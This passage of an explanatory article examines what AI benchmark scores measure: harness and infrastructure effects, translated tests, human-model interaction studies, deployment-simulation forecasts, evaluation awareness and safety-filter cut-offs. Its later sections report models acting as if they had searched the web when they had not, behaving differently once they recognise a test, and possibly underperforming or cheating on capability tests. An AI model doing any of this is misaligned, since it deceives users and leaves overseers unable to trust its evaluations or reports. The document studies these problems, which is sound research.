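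How much such a fault changes a score depends on how the evaluator counts it. If 10% of requests fail, a model that would otherwise score 80% scores 72% when the evaluator counts failed requests as wrong, but still 80% when the evaluator repeats them until they succeed. Epoch AI counted failures as wrong in this experiment because it wanted to measure the providers, but it normally fixes errors before publishing a score. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize marks tasks as incorrect if a model couldn't produce the full output. These faults affect newer models more. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators mostly want to test new models straight away, before providers have fixed the bugs.

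Hardware can also affect scores. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* found that the same model scored differently on the same prompts when run on two different graphics chips using 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, the scores agreed to two decimal places. The experiment used diffusion models, which refine a whole passage of text in steps, so the effect may be smaller or larger in other language models.

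The programming interface an evaluator uses to reach a model can have a larger effect. The developer MiniMax claims, according to Epoch AI, that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, through MiniMax's own interface than through the widely used Chat Completions interface. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses interface. Both companies have an interest in these results, but such differences are plausible if one interface passes less of the model's earlier work back to it.

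### How much the harness matters

For agents, the harness also controls how much of a long conversation the model can still read. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as model improvements, so readers need to know which harness produced them.

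A gap between two single runs may be partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 tau-bench tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. Repeating one Claude Sonnet 4.6 run with nothing changed gave a score of 0.867 instead of 0.733, a difference of two tasks.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used repeated runs as a baseline for judging the effect of changing the harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open product OpenCode and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they measured the share of tasks whose result switched between pass and fail across two runs. The median share was 13% when they repeated a run, 13% when they swapped the harness and 26% when they swapped the model. No harness was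 consistently best.

The harness may still have had an effect, because with only 45 tasks, Liu and Han would have detected even a 13-point difference in pass rates only about half the time. A larger set of 445 tasks could reliably reveal differences of about 5 points, and on that set Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode ended 34 attempts when the model's reply hit the length limit, and nearly all of them failed. Claude Code instead asked the model to continue. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the cutoffs explaining the lower score, but the increase was not statistically significant.

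OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, so it wasn't simply a worse harness. On the larger set with the same model, the two were less than 2 points apart over two runs. In the first run, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which would have been statistically significant if that run had been tested alone.

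Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which ran three open models on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. Between the best and worst harness for each model, GLM-5.3's score differed by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. Two of the harnesses gave the agent a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts the agent rebuilt part of the software with its version, and the grader then crashed. Dan and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, although the crashes had nothing to do with the models' skill.

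The larger gaps in earlier comparisons may have several causes. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to a benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, so some apparent harness effects come from faulty connections. Newer models may also depend less on their harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o in different harnesses, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But those scores come from different sources, and the second range mixes two models.

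The harness often changes the cost more than the score. In Liu and Han's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but did not pass detectably more tasks. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per solved task in the mini-SWE-agent harness as in Pi.

### Ranking models or ranking complete systems

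If some models suit some harnesses better than others, adding tasks can't produce a fully reliable ranking of the models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express this with a formula for a benchmark with n tasks and k harnesses:

reliability = M/(M + T/n + H/k + E/(nk))

- M is the variance between models, averaged over tasks and harnesses.
- T is the variance that arises because models differ in which tasks suit them.
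- H is the variance that arises because models differ in which harnesses suit them.
- E is the remaining variance, including noise.

Reliability lies between 0 and 1. The formula omits any harness effect that is the same for every model, because such an effect doesn't change the models' order. If H is half as large as M and the number of tasks is unlimited, reliability is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, with one harness and 0.89 with four.

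Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to 22 agent benchmarks. The reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. When they ranked fixed combinations of model and harness instead, the reliability rose to between 0.94 and 0.99, because a good match between the two then counts as part of the system's ability. With the harness coverage in their data, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

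We can apply the same formula to Dan and colleagues' results. The model accounted for 2.65% of the variance in their outcomes and the match between model and harness for 0.36%. Another 65% was variation between runs and tasks that neither explained. With 642 tasks and one harness, the reliability is 2.65/(2.65 + 0.36 + 65/642), or about 0.85. This is a rough figure from three models, but it suggests that one harness can rank models fairly well on some benchmarks. On others, a leaderboard may rank combinations of model and harness well but rank models badly.

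### Memory and time limits

Agents run programs that need memory, so resource limits can affect their scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest limit, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

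Part of that gap came from infrastructure errors and part from a real improvement in what the agent could do. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut the share of tasks with infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores changed no more than noise would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the agent solve tasks in ways that hadn't been possible before.

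One task asks the agent to fit a statistical network to data. Some models begin by installing many standard software packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the run crashes before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with the tools already installed. The memory limit therefore affects whether the task favours economical agents or agents that make good use of large resources. A company could reasonably want either kind, depending on the computers it has.

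On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, giving the agent five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. It also recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the agent, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end an otherwise sound attempt.

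The benchmark's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set the limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games. The system sees a grid, gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and rules by acting. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people needed. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, deliberately used a simple harness without tools.

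In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced low scores partly to that harness. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still saw its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

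ARC Prize published results for both approaches when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. These are the scores on games that ARC Prize keeps from the public:

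| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is about 36 points, and the run with the Provider Adapter cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the other run. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score under its testing policy, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% could be noise. But noise is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 35 points at all six effort levels.

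ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the comparable one because every company's model can use the same minimal interface. OpenAI included the 99.9% in its launch announcement, and many reports compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW made this mistake too, and its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement. Comparisons of other companies' models need the same care. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test in July, but TNW reports that it cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

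"Like for like" here means that every model is tested with the same procedure, which may still suit some models better than others. Losing private reasoning probably hurts a model trained to rely on it more than one that writes its plans in visible notes. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage under those conditions. This is a good reason to care about the Standard score, but it doesn't show that the harness handicaps today's models equally.

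The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to people using the model with those features on. OpenAI says it keeps reasoning and uses compaction in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, and other developers can turn on both through its interface. So 99.9% fairly describes what the model can do on these games with both features on. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

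A harness can also contain its builders' knowledge of the test. The Decoder reported on an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter is much less open to this objection, because keeping a model's reasoning doesn't give the model any information about a particular game.

### A common harness or the best available one

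Epoch AI recommends a standardized scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and leading products, such as Claude Code, for finding out what the best systems can do. The two aims conflict because adapting the scaffold to each model makes it harder to tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the adaptation.

The choice of harness can affect close rankings. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Fable 5 scores 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. GPT-5.5 scores 83.2% in Codex, which places it below Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code but above it in Terminus 2. All three scores have margins of error of more than 2 points, so neither ranking is certain.

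Picking the harness with the highest score also biases that score upward. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good for a model, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Rival models should get the same amount of tuning, since a developer's own model may otherwise win because its engineers spent far more time on its harness.

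Even an unbiased score in the best available harness shows only what people have managed to get out of the model so far. If a safety team wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, the model's failure in a weak harness is poor evidence that it can't, because an attacker may build a better harness.

### When the model becomes part of a product

A company that builds a product on a tested model also chooses a prompt, tools, limits and a provider. Suppose an insurer uses GPT-6 Astra to process claims. To save money, its engineers discard the model's reasoning after every step, stop any command after 30 seconds and limit replies to a few hundred words. The product uses the same weights that OpenAI and ARC Prize tested, but neither the 62.7% nor the 99.9% is a score for it, because it is a different measured system.

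The insurer can measure its own system by running a sample of real claims through the complete product at least twice, under the limits it will have in use. That measurement will go out of date. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, far too many to test each one fully, and another that 35 successive releases of one harness nearly doubled its token use without a significant gain in score.

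Terminal-Bench's version numbers provide a practical rule for how much of an evaluation to repeat after a change. A change to the tasks, the prompt, the tools or the resources requires a new run. If only the scoring program has changed, the evaluator can grade the saved results again, and if only the documentation has changed, the old scores remain valid. The insurer would have to run the claims again if it raised the 30-second limit or switched to another provider, even though the model is the same.

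## Scores with other users, languages and tasks

Suppose the insurer starts using its claims product, unchanged, in a second office. In London, where the company ran its test, the product handled 82 of 100 sample claims correctly. In Warsaw, with the same claims translated into Polish, it handles 70 correctly. The product may do worse work in Polish, or the translators may have introduced errors into some of the claims. The insurer can't tell which from the scores alone, but the first problem requires a better product for Warsaw and the second a better test.

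### What makes two scores comparable

Let θ be a system's level of the property we want to measure, X its score and c the context. Meredith's definition of measurement invariance, from 1993, requires that

F(x | θ, c) = F(x | θ) for all x, θ and c

Suppose that F(x | θ, c), the chance that a system at level θ scores x or less in context c, is the same in every context. Then once we know a system's level, knowing the context doesn't help us predict its scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, call this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups.

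The definition allows θ to differ between contexts. If the product reads Polish badly, its level is lower in Warsaw, and a good test should give it a lower score there. Invariance fails when a product that is equally good in both offices gets different scores, for example because a translator left out a date needed for the answer.

To tell the two cases apart, the insurer has to define θ. If θ is skill at handling claims in whatever language they arrive in, weak Polish is part of what the test should measure. If θ is knowledge of the company's insurance rules, weak Polish distorts the measurement, as a noisy room does in a school exam.

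Invariance can also fail by degrees. Sühr and colleagues describe a simple model in which each score depends on the property along a straight line:

X = α + λθ + ε

α is a fixed amount added to every system's score, λ (the loading) is how strongly the score responds to the property, and ε is noise. The table applies the formula to two invented systems, leaving out the noise.

| Version of the test | System at θ = 60 | System at θ = 80 | Gap |
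|---|---|---|---|
| English, X = 10 + 0.8θ | 58 | 74 | 16 |
| First translation, X = 4 + 0.8θ | 52 | 68 | 16 |
| Second translation, X = 4 + 0.6θ | 40 | 52 | 12 |

The first translation lowers every system's score by 6 points. It would be a mistake to compare one system's English score with its translated score, but the gap between the two systems is the same in both languages. Psychologists call this weaker condition metric invariance. Scores on the second translation also change less with the property being measured, so the gap shrinks and only the order of the systems stays the same.

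### A question that got harder in translation

MGSM is a benchmark of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. In the German version, every additional glass costs 60%. If the question asked for the price of ten glasses, the answer to the English version would be $40, with five glasses at $5 and five at $3. The answer to the German version would be $32, but the answer key would still have $40. A model that reads the German carefully will be marked wrong, while one that has memorised the English original may be marked right.

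In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found this problem while trying to explain why strong models did so much worse in French than in English. Some causes were mistranslations like this one. Others were in the scoring program, which did not handle French numbers written with a dot where English has a comma, such as 2.000 for two thousand, or convert the Bengali numerals that some models used when answering in Bengali. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the team corrected the questions and the scoring.

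| Model | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, before | 97.6 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5, after | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 98.4 | 86.8 | 45.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, after | 100.0 | 98.0 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B, before | 97.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B, after | 99.6 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 81.2 |

GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. Reading the numbers properly raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. But gpt-oss 20B still does 18 points worse in Swahili than in English, which probably reflects a real weakness in the model. A reader of the original scores could not have distinguished gaps caused by errors in the benchmark from gaps in a model's ability.

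But the repair method made a small gap more likely. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again. If the models still couldn't solve a question, they repeated this or reworded it. A question that was correctly translated but harder in French could also have become easier. This affects the claim that the gap has almost vanished for the strongest models, but not the point about number formats or the mistake about the glasses, which anyone who reads German can confirm.

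### Comparing the questions one at a time

Psychologists call a question like the one about the glasses a case of differential item functioning. In the notation of Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, question i has this fault if

P(Xᵢ = 1 | θ, g = 1) ≠ P(Xᵢ = 1 | θ, g = 0)

where Xᵢ = 1 means a correct answer and g marks the group, here the German or the English version. It is a failure of measurement invariance in a single question. Nobody can observe θ directly, so in practice evaluators use the score on the rest of the test as a stand-in for it.

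Suppose many models take each version. We sort the results into two bands by score on every question except the one about the glasses, with 50 English and 50 German results in each band. Then we look only at the glasses question.

| Score on the other questions | Correct in English | Correct in German | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 6 |
| High | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 6 |

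In the low band, the odds of a correct answer are 30 to 20 in English and 10 to 40 in German, so they are six times as high in English. The high band gives the same ratio. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the bands:

combined odds ratio = Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ)

- Aₖ and Bₖ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in English in band k.
- Cₖ and Dₖ are the same for German.
- Nₖ is the total number of results in the band.

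This gives (12 + 9)/(2 + 1.5) = 6. A question that behaves the same way in both languages would have a ratio near 1. Looking at the bands separately also helps, because a question that favours English among weak models and German among strong ones can have a combined ratio of 1.

The ratio can't show why a question behaves differently, so somebody still has to read the question. The method would also miss a translation that made every question harder by the same amount, because no question would stand out. A comparison of anchor tasks has the same problem when all of them have leaked.

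Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, made such comparisons for about 100 models, using anchor questions instead of score bands. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested the remaining questions for shifts in difficulty. On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested questions were significantly harder or easier than in English, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. The other benchmark was Global MMLU (Singh et al., 2025), a multilingual version of MMLU designed to address cultural and linguistic bias in translated tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, and Swahili had the highest rate, 69%.

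Among the questions whose difficulty shifted significantly, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty. On Global MMLU, the order of difficulty was more stable for science and medicine than for the humanities, business and social sciences. This may be because a chemical formula means the same in every language, while a question about law or customs doesn't.

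All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger models may show fewer shifts. Dhar and colleagues also appear to have used the original version of MGSM, in which case some of the shifts they found were probably caused by the errors that Peter and colleagues corrected. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular questions more than from whole languages, so evaluators can often fix it by retranslating or removing those questions.

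In a translated safety test, a judge's error rates can differ between languages, just as they can between systems. If the judge misses more violations in Polish than in English, an assistant may look safer in Polish without behaving any better. To detect this, the evaluator would need Polish speakers to label some of the answers, because comparing the translated questions one by one wouldn't reveal it.

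### People using the model

Most tests give the model a complete, well-written question. People often leave something out when they ask a model a question, and they don't always follow its advice. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters by putting the same questions to models alone, to people alone, and to people who could chat with a model.

The 396 questions came from MMLU and covered mathematics, physics and moral judgment. In the main study, 650 paid participants were randomly assigned to use either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They got a bonus for every correct answer and could phrase their messages however they liked. Half had to try each question on their own before asking the model, and the rest could ask it straight away.

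The usual way of running MMLU, in which the model replies with a single letter, poorly predicted the accuracy of people using the model, with an average difference of 21 percentage points. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer freely. On individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy when it answered freely on its own and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if both had come from the same distribution.

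GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate on average. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the model and 5 among those who tried the question first. If people took the model's answer on 40% of the questions and relied on their own judgment for the rest, that alone would reduce a 25-point gap between models to a 10-point gap between their users. The conversations suggest that other factors also mattered. Users made the questions more ambiguous than the test did, which hurt both models, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

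So GPT-4o was still more accurate than Llama on average when people used the models, but not by 25 points. Which gap matters to a buyer depends on the product. Software that automatically sends the model complete questions is closer to the original test. A help desk where customers type in their own words is closer to the study, though its customers may behave differently from people who earn a bonus for getting school questions right. Both models are now old, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details.

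This difference matters more for medical advice. The current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a randomised study that Bean and colleagues published in 2026. In the study, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with one of three language models and others in a control group without one. They had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, for instance whether to seek urgent care. The models did well on the scenarios when tested alone. But people who used them chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

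In Bean and colleagues' analysis, people and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had trouble using the models' suggestions. The scenarios were invented, so the results don't measure how often real patients are harmed, but they show that a good score on medical questions is weak evidence that the public will make better decisions with the model. Medical expertise may not remove these problems. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

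### Forecasts checked against real traffic

A developer can also compare its test results with how a model behaves after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT, for instance by producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving a user about its use of tools.

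The method takes real conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grading model checks the new model's real conversations.

OpenAI's older tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor sample of what people ask. Williams and colleagues compared the older tests with the simulation on kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether each kind would become more or less common in 92% of cases, and the older tests did so in 54%, which is close to chance.

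The simulation did less well when compared with a simple forecast that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no more accurate on average. Many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which made the no-change forecast hard to improve on. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

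The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why such errors happen, Williams and colleagues made two comparisons:

- They ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own period and compared the result with its real rate. The model and the kind of traffic are the same, so a difference points to the simulated environment.
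- They ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own. Here the model and the environment are the same, so a difference points to a change in what users ask.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the product, which were a bigger problem than changes in the users. If the test environment had copied the real one perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

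Copying the environment is hardest for agents, because their work depends on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools used in internal coding work, then asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. When the simulator had only the conversation to go on, the third model picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

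The forecasts hold only for the kind of traffic that was sampled. The ChatGPT data excluded business customers, developers who use OpenAI's programming interface, and conversations with attached files. A simulation is also likely to miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Outsiders usually can't get recent traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

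OpenAI ran this study on its own models. Its researchers updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, but they fixed the predictions before looking at the production results. It would be good for other developers to publish forecasts before a release and then report how accurate the forecasts were.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, its score partly reflects the test setting and may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use.

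Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the cases that it takes for tests and 5% of those that it takes for real. If it recognises a share r of the cases as tests, its overall rate is

rate = 0.01r + 0.05(1 − r)

In a safety test where the model recognises 90% of the cases as tests, the rate is 1.4%. In real use, where it mistakes 5% of the cases for tests, the rate is 4.8%, more than three times as high. But if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, both rates are 5%, and recognising the test doesn't distort the score. So we need to know both how often a model recognises tests and how its behaviour changes when it does.

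The bias can also go the other way. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has noticed that its actions there have no consequences. In a test of capabilities, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

One way to measure awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise that Anthropic reported, from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts miss any model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

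Asking the model directly gives higher figures. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38% of the records from real use. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, which is another argument for the method.

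Li and colleagues had 12 models classify a more varied collection of 746 records. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These figures also depend on the evaluator's choices. Using one set of questions for every model lowered some results by up to 8 points. It also mattered which model had produced the real conversations, since all the judges rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural.

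A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that recognition and changes in behaviour can diverge considerably. There is also evidence that awareness can change behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness, and safety-relevant behaviour changed as a result. Such experiments are more informative than comparing cases in which a model mentions a test with cases in which it doesn't, because the cases with a mention may contain more extreme scenarios.

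*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The paper also reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal signals of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, at least somewhat reliably.

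The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested when given safety tests and when given prompts from real use. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates rule out one warning sign but don't establish that the model would behave the same way in use.

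### Human tests given to models

Giving a model a test designed for people is the biggest change of context. Researchers have given language models personality questionnaires, intelligence tests and university entrance exams, and have often described the results in the terms they would use for a person.

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop giving human personality tests to AI models. Psychologists choose and score the questions in these tests by studying how people answer them, so the meaning of a score depends on patterns in human answers, which a model's answers may not follow. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

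A model can also easily get a human-looking result on a personality test. These tests often mix statements such as "I am talkative" with opposites such as "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring for the second kind. If half the statements are reversed and a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything, half its answers count as 4 and the other half as 2, so its average is 3. In one reference sample, human averages on the five main traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that ignored the questions in this way would look like an average person.

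A better check is to estimate the loadings λ separately for people and models and compare them. If they differ, either the test is flawed for models or the trait works differently in them, if they have it at all. Sühr and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues on tests of sexism, racism and morality, in which models' scores did not match their rankings in actual tasks. That is a problem even for someone who only wants to predict what models will do and doesn't care whether they have personalities.

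The case for using such tests is mostly practical. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *AIPsychoBench* that models have so many artificial neurons that examining them is very difficult, whereas questionnaires are a feasible way to describe a model's behaviour. They gave six models 21 questionnaires with 112 subscales in eight languages. The models often refused to answer or gave a neutral reply, so the team told them to role-play someone taking a psychological test. This raised the share of usable answers from 70% to 90% and changed scores by about 2 to 3% on average.

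On 43 of the 112 subscales, the scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2%. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. The models may express different attitudes in Arabic, perhaps because they learned from different texts. The translated questions may also mean something slightly different, since the team used machine translation and checked only samples by hand. Whatever the cause, a model's high score for religious self-worth in one language doesn't show that it would score high in every language.

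Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, want to keep the methods of psychological testing without assuming that a model has a human mind. They would measure tendencies that matter to users, such as how easily a model gives in to a confident user who is wrong, or whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The result would be a profile instead of a single score, and it would apply to a stated domain and version of the model. Evaluators would keep checking the profile as the model or its use changed. They also want the questions to change, so that developers can't train a model on a fixed list.

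Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin disagree with Sühr and colleagues less than the titles suggest, since both call for new tests designed for AI. The main difference is that Sühr and colleagues list problems researchers should solve before proposing such tests, while Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin already name the traits they want to measure. Those traits need the same evidence as any others. For example, a model that resists false claims about medicine may give in to false claims about law, in which case "resistance to suggestion" would refer to two different properties.

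Limiting a profile to tested contexts seems sensible even for people who reject the rest of the proposal. The insurer could list its product's results for English and Polish claims separately, along with the model version, the date and the kind of clerk who used the product. If the insurer then opened an office in Prague, the entry for Czech would stay blank until someone had tested the product there.

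## Cut-offs that trigger safety decisions

The insurer's product also has a safety filter, which looks for harmful messages such as attempts to get another customer's medical records. It gives every message a score and blocks those above a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the insurer needs to know how accurate the filter is, how many harmful messages to expect and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

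### How often a flag is right

Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If b is the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful, then

share of flags that are right = 0.95b/(0.95b + 0.01(1 − b))

The table applies this to a million messages.

| Base rate | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
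| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The filter's two error rates are the same in every row. In the last row, more than 99 of every 100 people it stops have done nothing wrong.

That may still be acceptable. Suppose missing a harmful message is K times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If a message has a chance p of being harmful, blocking it does less expected damage than letting it through when

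pK > 1 − p, or p > 1/(K + 1)

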